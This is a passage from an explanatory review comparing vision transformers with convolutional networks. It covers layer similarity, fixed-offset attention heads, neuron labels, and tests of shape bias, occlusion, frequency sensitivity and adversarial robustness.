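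If each layer has only one neuron, CKA is the squared correlation between the two neurons. Suppose a neuron outputs 1, 1, −1 and −1 for two cats and two dogs. Its CKA is 0.8 with a neuron that outputs 3, 1, −1 and −3, and 0 with a neuron that outputs 1, −1, 1 and −1, perhaps because one animal of each kind is in bright light. CKA stays the same if you reorder a layer's neurons, rotate its output space or multiply all its outputs by the same number.

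By this measure, the lower and higher layers of a ViT were very similar, while those of a ResNet were much less similar and formed distinct stages. Roughly the lower half of a ResNet's layers matched the lowest quarter of a ViT's, and the upper half of the ResNet matched about the next third of the ViT. The last third of the ViT was less similar to all of the ResNet's layers. Raghu and colleagues think this is because these layers mainly process the class token, an extra token from which the model computes its output.

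They then selected groups of heads from the first block of a ViT, from the most local to the most global, and used CKA to compare each group's output with the lower layers of a ResNet. The similarity fell steadily as the heads' mean attention distance grew, so local heads produce features closer to those of early convolutions. CKA can't show whether these heads attend at fixed offsets, because it compares only outputs, and different computations can produce similar outputs.

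Raghu and colleagues also measured effective receptive fields, the parts of the input that influence the output at one position. They computed the gradient of a layer's output at the centre of the image with respect to every input pixel and averaged it over 32 images. The receptive fields in ResNets were small and grew gradually across layers, while those in ViTs were larger from the start and became global about halfway through the network.

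Even so, each token in the ViT continued to depend strongly on its own patch because of the residual (or skip) connection. When Raghu and colleagues measured the attention output before this connection, that dependence was much weaker. They also divided the length of the vector on the skip connection by the length of what the layer adds to it, and found much higher ratios in ViT than in ResNet. In the first half of the ViT, the class token passed through nearly unchanged while the layers altered the patch tokens. The pattern reversed in the second half.

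To test the role of skip connections, the researchers trained ViTs with these connections removed from a single block. The layers before that block had little similarity to those after it, and removing the connections from a middle block lowered accuracy by 4%. Much of the similarity between lower and higher layers therefore comes from skip connections copying information forward.

Some differences between ViTs and ResNets come from how they use their final-layer outputs to classify an image. In the final layer of a standard ViT, most tokens still resembled the image patch at their own position, while ResNet outputs resembled patches over a wide area. But a ResNet averages its outputs over all positions before classifying, while a ViT uses the class token. When Raghu and colleagues trained a ViT with averaging instead, its tokens also became less tied to their positions. Comparing standard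 models therefore doesn't separate the effect of the classification method from that of attention.

### Heads with a fixed offset

Walmer and colleagues examined the direction of attention as well as its distance. They shifted each patch's attention map to put that patch at the centre, then averaged the maps over all patches and 5,000 images. A head that attends to a fixed offset from each patch appears in this average as a spot beside the centre.

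Some of the local heads they found attended almost entirely to their own patch, others to a round neighbourhood, and others to a strip along a row or column. In all six models they also found heads that attended to a point or region next to the current patch, either vertically or horizontally. They call these offset local attention heads, and the examples they show come from layers 2 to 5.

These heads are the closest match to the construction found so far in standard vision transformers. They developed from random weights under very different training tasks, in attention layers without convolution. The label-trained model uses the original ViT's absolute position encodings, so a model can learn approximate shifts without a relative encoding, as the shift lemma allows.

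Walmer and colleagues argue that vision transformers need offset heads. A head with a round neighbourhood can detect that one feature is near another, but not which is on the left. A convolution can do this easily because it has a different weight for every offset. This explains why offset heads are useful, but finding them in six models does not prove that they are necessary. Testing that would require removing them, or preventing them from forming, and measuring what the model loses.

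A full 3×3 convolution would also need diagonal offsets, and all of its heads would have to be in the same layer. Five heads in one layer, one attending to the patch itself and one to each of its four direct neighbours, would give a plus-shaped kernel. Each model has some offset heads, but this does not show that any layer has all five.

In *Vision Transformers are Circulant Attention Learners*, Han, Li and colleagues (2025) examined attention matrices from DeiT. In several of them, the attention pattern moved with the query patch, much as the window of a convolution does. If the pattern moves exactly this way and wraps around at the edges of the image, the matrix is called block circulant, and multiplying by it is a convolution whose kernel covers the whole image.

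The researchers then built this property into the network. For each offset δ, they replaced the individual scores with their average over all N patches,

$$\tilde s_\delta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_t s_{t,\,t+\delta},$$

and applied the softmax to these averages. Every patch now has the same attention pattern. A DeiT-small trained with this restriction reached 79.7% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 79.8% for the ordinary version. Separate attention patterns for different patches are therefore almost unnecessary for this task, at least if the network trains under the restriction from the beginning.

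Although their learned patterns can be nearly uniform across positions, these layers still differ from a convolutional layer because their scores depend on the image. A convolutional layer applies the same kernel to every image, and its kernel usually covers a small window. Han and colleagues show an example in which the network produced one kernel shaped like a bird and another shaped like a wire, both of which appeared in the image. Other kernels had more general shapes, such as strips and crosses.

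### Local heads from a change in training

Local attention can also appear with much less data than Raghu and colleagues' large models needed. In *Inducing Spatial Locality in Vision Transformers through the Training Protocol*, Santiago Toledo and Martínez (2026) trained a small ViT with eight layers of eight heads on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet, datasets of 50,000 to 100,000 training images. The baseline protocol used only random crops and horizontal flips. The "modern" protocol added three techniques. AutoAugment changes the shapes and colours in the images (on Tiny-ImageNet, simpler colour changes replaced it). Label smoothing makes the target labels slightly less certain. CutMix pastes a rectangle from one image into another and mixes their labels in proportion to the area.

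On CIFAR-100, the smallest mean attention distance of any head was 0.316 with the baseline and 0.008 with the modern protocol. The researchers then tried every combination of the three techniques on this dataset.

| Techniques added to the baseline | Test accuracy | Smallest mean attention distance |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48.53% | 0.316 |
| Label smoothing | 49.19% | 0.315 |
| AutoAugment | 55.22% | 0.254 |
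| AutoAugment and label smoothing | 55.60% | 0.210 |
| CutMix | 55.12% | 0.021 |
| CutMix and label smoothing | 55.11% | 0.024 |
| CutMix and AutoAugment | 60.34% | 0.009 |
| All three | 63.38% | 0.008 |

With the other techniques unchanged, adding CutMix lowered the smallest distance by a factor of about 13 or more in all four comparisons. Each row comes from a single training run, but a result this consistent is unlikely to be due to chance. The smaller drop with AutoAugment might be due to chance.

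To interpret the distances, we need their scale. The images form an 8×8 grid of patches, and Santiago Toledo and Martínez divide all distances by the diagonal of the grid, which is $7\sqrt2$ patches. An adjacent patch is therefore at a distance of

$$\frac{1}{7\sqrt2} \approx 0.101,$$

and a diagonal neighbour is at 0.143. A head that attends evenly to all 64 patches has a mean distance of about 0.418, so the most local head in the baseline, at 0.316, is still closer to uniform attention than to a small kernel.

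The head at 0.008 has the opposite problem, because it attends almost entirely to the current patch. Every other patch is at least 0.101 away, so at most 0.008/0.101, or 8%, of the attention can go to other patches. The head is nearly a 1×1 convolution, like the heads that Walmer and colleagues found attending to their own position. In a 3×3 convolution, only one of the nine heads would look like this. The other eight would have distances of 0.101 or 0.143, apart from effects at the borders.

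The modern protocol made the whole first layer more local on CIFAR-100. Some of its other heads could attend to neighbours, but the smallest distance doesn't show whether they do, because it describes only one head out of 64. On the other two datasets, the smallest distance fell from 0.317 to 0.199 (CIFAR-10) and from 0.301 to 0.244 (Tiny-ImageNet). Even these lower values are larger than the distance to a diagonal neighbour. Border effects aside, these networks therefore have no head that attends sharply to any patch in a 3×3 window, including the patch itself.

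Santiago Toledo and Martínez attribute the effect of CutMix to the need to classify an image from only part of it, which would push early layers to use information from small neighbourhoods. This explanation poorly fits a head that attends to its own patch, since such a head collects nothing from neighbouring patches. Alternatively, attention to other patches may become less reliable when some of them come from a different image.

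In the same experiment, CutMix alone and AutoAugment alone raised accuracy by almost the same amount, but only CutMix produced a head with a very short attention distance. A network can therefore become more accurate without its attention becoming more local, which is another reason for caution about the link that Raghu and colleagues suggest between local attention and accuracy.

### Previous-token heads in language models

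In text, the simplest convolutional head attends to the previous token. Such heads are common in language models and are part of induction head circuits. One head copies information about each token to the token after it. A second head then attends to earlier tokens that came right after a copy of the current token. If "Ada Lovelace" occurred earlier and the current token is "Ada", the circuit finds "Lovelace" and makes it a likely continuation.

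Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying the Slash Pattern in Attention*, searched Gemma-7B, Llama3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B for heads that attend to any fixed offset, counted in tokens back from the current token, which is offset zero. Using 500 texts of 6,000 tokens each, they selected heads that put an average of at least 0.1 of their attention on one offset. All three models had such heads at offsets below 5. The threshold is dozens of times higher than uniform attention would give at this length, but a head can meet it while putting 90% of its attention elsewhere. Cheng and colleagues also found peaks at offsets above 1,000, where the average weight was about 0.001.

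*WavePrune* (2026) uses a stricter definition, closer to the requirement for a convolution. A head qualifies at offset Δ if at least a fraction 1 − η of tokens put at least 1 − ε of their attention on the token Δ places back. With ε and η both at 0.05, at least 95% of tokens must put at least 95% of their attention there. A head that gives the previous token a weight of 0.1 at every position passes the looser test but fails this one.

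Cheng and colleagues tested whether the heads ignore content by replacing the texts with random tokens. The heads they had selected kept their patterns. For most of these heads, the average weight on the offset stayed above half its value on real text, and it was generally as high or higher. This is a stronger test than averaging over natural images, which share many regularities.

They also found out how the heads produce a fixed offset. The three models use a rotary position encoding, which turns each query and key by angles proportional to the token's position. In the selected heads, the queries or keys were almost the same for every token before this rotation. The score between tokens i and j is then approximately

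$$\sum_{l} A_l \cos\big(\theta_l\,(i-j) + \varphi_l\big),$$

with fixed frequencies $\theta_l$ and with amplitudes $A_l$ and phases $\varphi_l$ that hardly depend on the tokens. The head attends to the offset where the cosines add up to a peak. The shift lemma of Kong and colleagues uses a sum of the same form, with equal amplitudes and with phases that make every cosine peak at the intended offset. Trained language models have thus found a version of this construction. In the models, the high and medium frequencies do most of the work.

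The queries and keys are so uniform partly because the token vectors share a similar component in one direction, which the query and key matrices pick out. Cheng and colleagues attribute the uniformity in Qwen2.5 to large constant terms added to the queries and keys. They also prove that gradient descent produces fixed-offset heads in a shallow transformer trained on a regression task if the token vectors share such a component and the rotation frequencies meet a certain condition.

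Individual heads in language models therefore meet the requirements for a convolution better than most heads described in vision transformers, but it is less clear whether they combine into one. Cheng and colleagues' examples from Qwen2.5 have offsets of 0, 1 and 2, which would make a kernel of size 3, but the heads are in layers 18, 21 and 1. A convolutional layer needs all its offsets in one layer, as in the Canon layers that some language models add for this purpose.

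### What individual neurons respond to

In *From Colors to Classes*, Dorszewski, Tětková and colleagues (2025) compared vision transformers with a convolutional network by labelling neurons in four transformers and in ResNet-50. For each neuron, they found the images that activated it most and used CLIP to choose the English word that fit them best. They kept only labels with an above-average fit, which left roughly 320 of the 768 neurons in each transformer layer.

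Colours were the most common labels in the first layer of the transformers. "Green" appeared 19 times in the first layer of the model trained on class labels. Textures and materials were most common in the middle layers, and objects, animals and plants in the last ones. The number of different labels roughly doubled from the early to the late layers. ResNet-50 had the same order, but its middle layers had more neurons for textures and fewer for objects and natural things than those of the transformers.

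The usual explanation for this order in convolutional networks is that each unit in the early layers takes input from only a small part of the image. Transformers have no such limit, so the order must have another cause. Dorszewski and colleagues suggest that complex concepts take several layers to compute. If so, any deep network might represent colours in earlier layers and objects in later ones, and finding this order in transformers too is weak evidence that attention layers have learned to convolve.

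Koresh, Gross and colleagues (2025), in *Unified CNNs and transformers underlying learning mechanism reveals multi-head attention modus vivendi*, make the stronger claim that convolutional networks and transformers learn by the same mechanism. They trained a compact seven-layer transformer on CIFAR-100. They attached a new classifier after each layer, then restricted it to one of the layer's 256 outputs at a time to see which of the 100 classes that output favours. Each output favoured a few small groups of classes, along with some noise. The signal-to-noise ratio rose from 1.74 after the first layer to 3.28 after the last, while the accuracy of the full classifier rose from 46% to 81%. Koresh and colleagues had previously found similar groups in convolutional networks.

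They also found that different attention heads specialised in different classes. But their transformer begins with a convolutional layer instead of the usual patches, which may explain some of the similarity. The measurements also concern which classes an output favours, and both a fixed convolutional filter and a content-dependent head can favour particular classes. The shared pattern therefore doesn't show whether the attention itself behaves like a convolution.

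## Whether trained vision transformers and convolutional networks behave alike on images

Some heads in trained vision transformers attend to fixed offsets, as a convolution does, but the whole network can still produce different outputs from a convolutional network. Researchers have compared the outputs on ordinary photographs and on images altered to test one property at a time. Different outputs for the same image mean that the two networks compute different functions, but the difference may come from the use of attention or convolution, the size of the networks, their training images, or training settings such as data augmentation and length of training.

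### Accuracy at large scale

Dosovitskiy and colleagues' largest ViT was slightly more accurate than a convolutional network pre-trained on the same images, and many researchers came to believe that transformers gain more from large datasets. Smith, Brock and colleagues (2023) tested this belief in *ConvNets Match Vision Transformers at Scale*. They pre-trained NFNets, a family of purely convolutional networks, on about four billion labelled images, fine-tuned them on ImageNet and compared the results with published ViT results.

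| Network | ImageNet accuracy | Pre-training time (TPU-v4 core hours) |
|---|---|---|
| NFNet-F7+ (convolutional) | 90.3% | 110,000 |
| ViT-g/14 | 90.2% | 120,000 |
| SoViT-400m/14 | 90.3% | 130,000 |
| ViT-G/14 | 90.45% | 280,000 |

With extra augmentation during fine-tuning, the NFNet reached 90.4%. The best NFNet without extra data had reached 86.8%, so convolutional networks also gain a lot from large-scale pre-training. The comparison with ViTs is not exact, because the ViTs trained on a smaller version of the dataset, with three billion images, and NFNets are optimised for the chips on which Smith and colleagues estimated the training times.

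Many earlier comparisons used the original ResNets, which are older than ViT and were usually trained with simpler methods. *A ConvNet for the 2020s* (2022) introduced ConvNeXt, a modernised convolutional network that is competitive with the Swin transformer on several vision tasks. Swin restricts attention to local windows and processes the image at several scales.

Convolutional networks have an advantage on small datasets, and overfitting does not seem to explain it. *How Do Vision Transformers Work?* (Park and Kim, 2022) trained several networks on CIFAR-100 with the same style of augmentation. Those with more built-in locality had lower test error and lower training loss. Overfitting would have given ViT a low training loss and a high test error, but it was worse on both, so it had trouble fitting the data. Restricting its attention to a 5×5 window, out of an 8×8 grid of tokens, lowered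 both. This agrees with the gains from a convolutional start, which also helped most when data were scarce.

### Single pixels as tokens

A standard ViT has some locality built in, because all 256 pixels of a 16×16 patch enter the network as one token. In *An Image is Worth More Than 16x16 Patches*, Nguyen, Assran and colleagues (2024) removed this locality by making every pixel a token with its own learned position vector. Nothing in this network indicates which pixels are neighbours.

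On CIFAR-100, a small ViT reached 86.4% accuracy with single pixels as tokens and 83.7% with 2×2 patches. On ImageNet at reduced resolution, a large ViT reached 76.9% with single pixels and 75.6% with 2×2 patches. In *Scaling Laws in Patchification*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) also found that accuracy rose as patches shrank, over a wider range of patch sizes. On 64×64 ImageNet images, DeiT-Base improved from 68.2% with 16×16 patches to 81.3% with single pixels. They also reached 84.6% on full 224×224 images with 50,176 tokens, but with a network based on Mamba, an alternative to attention whose computation grows only in proportion to the number of tokens.

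The pixel transformers show that a network can be accurate without built-in locality, but their gains don't imply that locality is harmful. A 64×64 image has 16 tokens with the largest patches and 4,096 with single pixels, so the pixel version does far more computation on each image. When Nguyen and colleagues instead kept the number of tokens fixed and shrank the image along with the patches, single pixels gave the worst accuracy, because the image was then only 14×14 pixels. In Park and Kim's experiments, very small patches also hurt ViT.

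Like convolutions, they still apply the same weights at every position. Nguyen and colleagues tested how much this weight sharing matters by rearranging the pixels of every image in the same way before cutting it into 16×16 patches. After 25,000 random swaps, the accuracy of ViT-Base fell from 82.8% to 57.6%, whereas removing the position vectors lowered it only to 81.2%. For a pixel transformer, a fixed rearrangement would just renumber the tokens. In an ordinary ViT, it fills each patch with pixels from all over the image, arranged differently in each patch, and the same linear map has to process every patch. Nguyen and colleagues suspect that the rearrangement is so damaging because sharing weights across patches is no longer useful.

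Accuracy does not show what the pixel transformer's attention layers compute. They may have learned local patterns from the data, as some heads in patch-based transformers do.

### Mistakes on the same images

Two equally accurate networks may fail on different images. Error consistency measures whether they fail on the same ones more often than chance would produce. If the networks have accuracies $p_1$ and $p_2$ and their mistakes are independent, both are right or both are wrong on a share of images equal to

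$$c_{\text{exp}} = p_1p_2 + (1-p_1)(1-p_2).$$

With $c_{\text{obs}}$ for the share actually observed, error consistency is

$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}.$$

Two networks agree on an image when both are right or both are wrong, even if their wrong labels differ. If each is right on 80% of images, they should agree on 68% by chance. If they agree on 84%, κ is 0.5.

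*Beyond accuracy* (2020) found that convolutional networks of different designs were highly consistent with one another, but that their consistency with humans was little above chance. In *Are Convolutional Neural Networks or Transformers more like human vision?*, Tuli, Dasgupta and colleagues (2021) applied the measure to four ViTs and a 50-layer ResNet, all pre-trained on the same two datasets. The test images had misleading textures, and each answer was one of 16 categories, such as bear, car or knife. The ViTs' mistakes were more consistent with human mistakes than the ResNet's were.

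The order reversed when Tuli and colleagues also compared which wrong labels were given. With 16 categories there are 240 kinds of mistake, such as calling a car a truck, and the ResNet's distribution over these kinds was closer to the human one. The ViTs also had at least 86 million weights, compared with about 26 million in a standard 50-layer ResNet. The study compares each network with humans, so it doesn't measure how often a ViT and a ResNet fail on the same image.

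Vishniakov, Shen and Liu (2023), in *ConvNet vs Transformer, Supervised vs CLIP*, compared better-matched networks. Their ConvNeXt and ViT have 89 and 87 million weights, were trained on the same datasets, and both reach 85.5% accuracy on ImageNet. At that accuracy, κ could range from −0.17, if the two never fail on the same image, to 1, if they fail on exactly the same images.

Vishniakov and colleagues used labels that describe what is unusual about each image, such as its pose, its lighting or an object blocking the view. For each of 16 such factors, they divided the error rate on the affected images by the overall error rate. The two networks had similar ratios for all factors except unusual style and people blocking the view, and both had their highest ratio for unusual textures. These ratios don't show whether the networks failed on the same images.

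### Shape and texture

A cat is recognisable by its outline or by its fur. The cue-conflict benchmark, which Geirhos and colleagues introduced, separates the two with images that combine the shape of one class with the texture of another, such as a keyboard covered in elephant skin. If a network names the shape $n_s$ times and the texture $n_t$ times, its shape bias is

$$\frac{n_s}{n_s+n_t}.$$

When an image combines the shape of one object with the texture of another, humans mostly classify it by shape, while early convolutional networks mostly classified it by texture. *Intriguing Properties of Vision Transformers* (Naseer, Ranasinghe and colleagues, 2021) found a higher shape bias in DeiT-small than in ResNet-50, which has about as many weights. *Delving Deep into the Generalization of Vision Transformers under Distribution Shifts* (2021) also found that ViTs were more shape-biased than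 convolutional networks, and that the bias was stronger in ViTs that were larger or used larger patches.

Training can increase shape bias in both families. When Tuli and colleagues fine-tuned a ViT and a ResNet on images with added blur, noise and colour changes, shape bias rose in both. *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust, shape-based AI vision* (2025) describes training on images processed to imitate how human vision develops from infancy. This substantially raised shape bias in ResNet-50 and the eight other architectures tested, which included convolutional networks and ViTs.

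Differences among convolutional networks can also be larger than the difference between the families. *Shape Bias and Robustness Evaluation via Cue Decomposition for Image Classification* (2025) reports a shape bias of 0.14 for ResNet-18, 0.20 for ResNet-152, 0.35 for a large ConvNeXt and 0.36 for a large Swin transformer. In Vishniakov and colleagues' matched pair, however, the ViT had a clearly higher shape bias than the ConvNeXt.

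*On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) examines problems with the benchmark itself. The score excludes answers that match neither the shape nor the texture, so a network that names the shape in 8% of images and the texture in 2% gets the same score as one that names them in 80% and 20%. When convolutional networks trained on ImageNet can choose from all their labels, they name the correct shape in only 4% of the images and the texture in 21%, on average, so three quarters of their answers are excluded. With the restricted list of labels that the benchmark prescribes, the averages are 20% and 30%. These averages correspond to shape biases of 0.16 with all labels and 0.40 with the restricted list, so the choice of labels alone can more than double the score.

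In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) suppressed one kind of information and measured how much accuracy remained. When they smoothed away fine texture, a ResNet-50 with basic training kept 80% of its original accuracy. So a network that strongly prefers texture over shape when the two conflict can still classify images fairly well with much of the texture gone.

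### Hidden and shuffled patches

Naseer and colleagues reported the largest difference between vision transformers and convolutional networks, using ImageNet images with random patches blacked out. With half the patches missing, the transformer DeiT-small still had 70% accuracy, while the convolutional ResNet-50 had 0.1%. With 90% missing, the larger DeiT-Base still had 37%. In the deeper layers, DeiT's attention concentrated on the visible parts of the image, and they attribute its tolerance of missing patches to this flexibility in where it attends.

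The test favours transformers in two ways. The DeiT models trained with heavy augmentation, and the black squares coincided with the patches that DeiT uses as tokens, so each square replaced whole tokens and left the others intact. A convolution's window crosses the edges of the squares, so its outputs there mix real and missing pixels. In a related test that shuffled pieces of the image, DeiT's accuracy peaked when the pieces matched its patches exactly. The difference between the networks is much smaller when an object in the photograph blocks the view. In that case, Vishniakov and colleagues' matched pair had similar error ratios.

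In *What do Vision Transformers Learn?*, Ghiasi, Kazemi and colleagues (2022) hid either the main object in each image or the background. With the background hidden, normalised top-5 accuracy (which counts an image as correct if its label is among the network's five best guesses) was 95.6% for ViT-B/16 and 89.7% for ResNet-50. With the object hidden, it was 31.6% and 18.7%. The ViTs they tested therefore made better use of whichever part remained, but the models were publicly available and had been trained differently.

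The effect of the training recipe is clearest for shuffled images. Burgert and colleagues cut images into a 6×6 grid and shuffled the pieces, which destroys most local shapes. They used 800 images from 16 categories and also tested humans.

| Viewer | Weights | Accuracy kept after shuffling | Accuracy kept after smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, basic recipe | 25.6 million | 28% | 80% |
| ResNet-50, modern recipe | 25.6 million | 62% | 87% |
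| ConvNeXtV2 | 28.6 million | 65% | 93% |
| ViT | 86.6 million | 64% | 92% |
| DeiT | 86.6 million | 73% | 93% |
| Humans | | 76% | 98% |

The first two rows are both ResNet-50. A better training recipe raised its result from 28% to 62%, almost as high as ViT, so a reader who compared only the first ResNet with the ViT could have attributed to attention a difference that training can nearly remove. Some of the difference may still come from the architecture. EfficientNet, a convolutional network, kept only 24%, and DeiT did better than every convolutional network in the study, though it has about three times as many weights as most of them. Burgert and colleagues caution that some modern augmentations resemble the test, since they also disrupt parts of the image.

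It is also unclear whether tolerance of shuffling is a good sign, because texture survives shuffling and a network could tolerate it by relying on texture. *Understanding and Improving Robustness of Vision Transformers through Patch-based Negative Augmentation* (2021) reports that training ViTs only on images with their patches disrupted in such ways raised their texture bias by 5 to 31 points.

Another test of shape recognition shows the object only as scattered dots or short line segments. Among models trained on the same version of ImageNet, *Contour Integration Underlies Human-Like Vision* (2025) found an average accuracy of 32.5% for convolutional networks and 31.2% for ViTs, a difference that was not statistically significant. This suggests that global attention does not make ViTs much better at assembling outlines.

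### Coarse and fine detail

Any image is a sum of wave patterns. Low spatial frequencies are the gradual changes in brightness across the image, and high frequencies are the fine detail. Averaging neighbouring values removes high frequencies. For example, averaging with weights of ¼, ½ and ¼ turns the alternating sequence 1, −1, 1, −1 into zeros and leaves a constant sequence unchanged. An attention head also averages its inputs.

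Park and Kim measured the frequencies in the outputs of successive layers. Convolutions in ResNet amplified high frequencies. Attention layers in ViT almost always reduced them, except in the first part of the network, where attention amplified them too. When Park and Kim added noise from a single frequency band to the images, high-frequency noise harmed ResNet most and low-frequency noise harmed ViT most.

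*Anti-Oversmoothing in Deep Vision Transformers via the Fourier Domain Analysis* (2022) goes further and argues that an attention block, even with several heads, can only represent low-pass filters, which favour low frequencies. Taken literally, this is too strong, because two heads with value weights of opposite sign can compute the edge detector (−1, 0, 1), which removes the constant part of its input. Trained attention tends to average its inputs, but the value weights can overcome this.

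Tests on filtered images agree with Park and Kim's measurements, though the agreement depends partly on which models were compared. Ghiasi and colleagues removed high frequencies from ImageNet images and found that ResNets lost far more accuracy than ViTs. *Improving Vision Transformers by Revisiting High-frequency Components* (2022) reports that ViT-Base did better than a ResNet on low frequencies but worse on high ones. ConViT and Swin, which have more convolutional structure, did better than ViT-Base on high frequencies and about as well on low ones.

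Only some convolutional networks are weak on blurred images. In the cue-decomposition study, the relative robustness score on images without high frequencies was 0.48 for ResNet-18, but 0.74 for the large ConvNeXt, a more modern convolutional network, and 0.72 for Swin. ConvNeXt still did better than Swin on images without low frequencies, where only fine detail remains, scoring 0.80 to Swin's 0.66.

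### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an image that an attacker has changed slightly to make a network give the wrong answer. Naseer and colleagues found ViTs harder to fool than convolutional networks. *Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?* (2021) repeated the comparison with a unified training set-up and found that convolutional networks trained with the transformers' recipe resisted attacks about as well. Transformers still did better on unusual images, such as corrupted or stylised ones, and the paper attributes this to attention. But Vishniakov and colleagues later found that ConvNeXt, which has no attention, was on average as robust as ViT on a set of such tests, so attention isn't necessary for this robustness.

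Adversarial examples can also show whether two networks use the same features. If they do, an image made for one should have a similar effect on the other. *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026) tests this with a reversed attack, which distorts an image so heavily that humans can no longer recognise it, while the network used to make it still labels it correctly. The paper then checks whether other networks also label it correctly.

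Networks mostly can't classify images made with a different network. At a high level of distortion, other networks kept on average 41% of their accuracy on images made with ResNet-18, 21% on those made with VGG-11, another convolutional network, and 15% on those made with a ViT. On images made with a convolutional network, a ViT kept 8 to 11 percentage points less of its accuracy than a second convolutional network did. The convolutional networks therefore share some features that the ViT doesn't use, or uses less. But the gap between ResNet-18 and VGG-11 as sources is larger than the gap between VGG-11 and the ViT, which means that much of what makes these images specific to one network doesn't depend on whether that network is convolutional or a transformer.

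### Whether the two families converge

Several results suggest that the two families become more alike as training data grow. Their accuracies match after pre-training on billions of images. Vishniakov and colleagues found a difference in shape bias between a ConvNeXt and a ViT trained with ordinary labels, but it almost vanished when both were trained with CLIP on 400 million captioned images. Ghiasi and colleagues generated images that strongly activate particular neurons and found that ViTs progress from edges and textures to whole objects, as convolutional networks do. The neuron labels of Dorszewski and colleagues agree with this finding.

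CLIP changes the training task as well as the images, so either the task or the data could explain the smaller difference in shape bias. The architectures have also become more similar, since ConvNeXt adopted design choices from transformers and Swin adopted local windows and several scales from convolutional networks. The similar scores of ConvNeXt and Swin are therefore weak evidence about whether an original ViT and an original ResNet behave alike.

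High accuracy also makes networks give the same answers. If two networks are each right on 99% of images, they must agree on at least 98% of them. So as networks become more accurate on ordinary photographs, their answers will become more alike even if their computations don't. The evidence that they compute differently comes mostly from unusual inputs, such as noise of one frequency or images distorted for a particular network, where the training data do not determine the answer.

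Researchers could distinguish between these explanations by training both architectures with the same recipe on increasing amounts of the same data and measuring κ between them. They would also need a baseline, κ between two runs of the same architecture, because even networks that differ only in their random starting weights do not make identical mistakes. If the two architectures are converging, κ between a ViT and a convolutional network should approach that baseline as the data grow.
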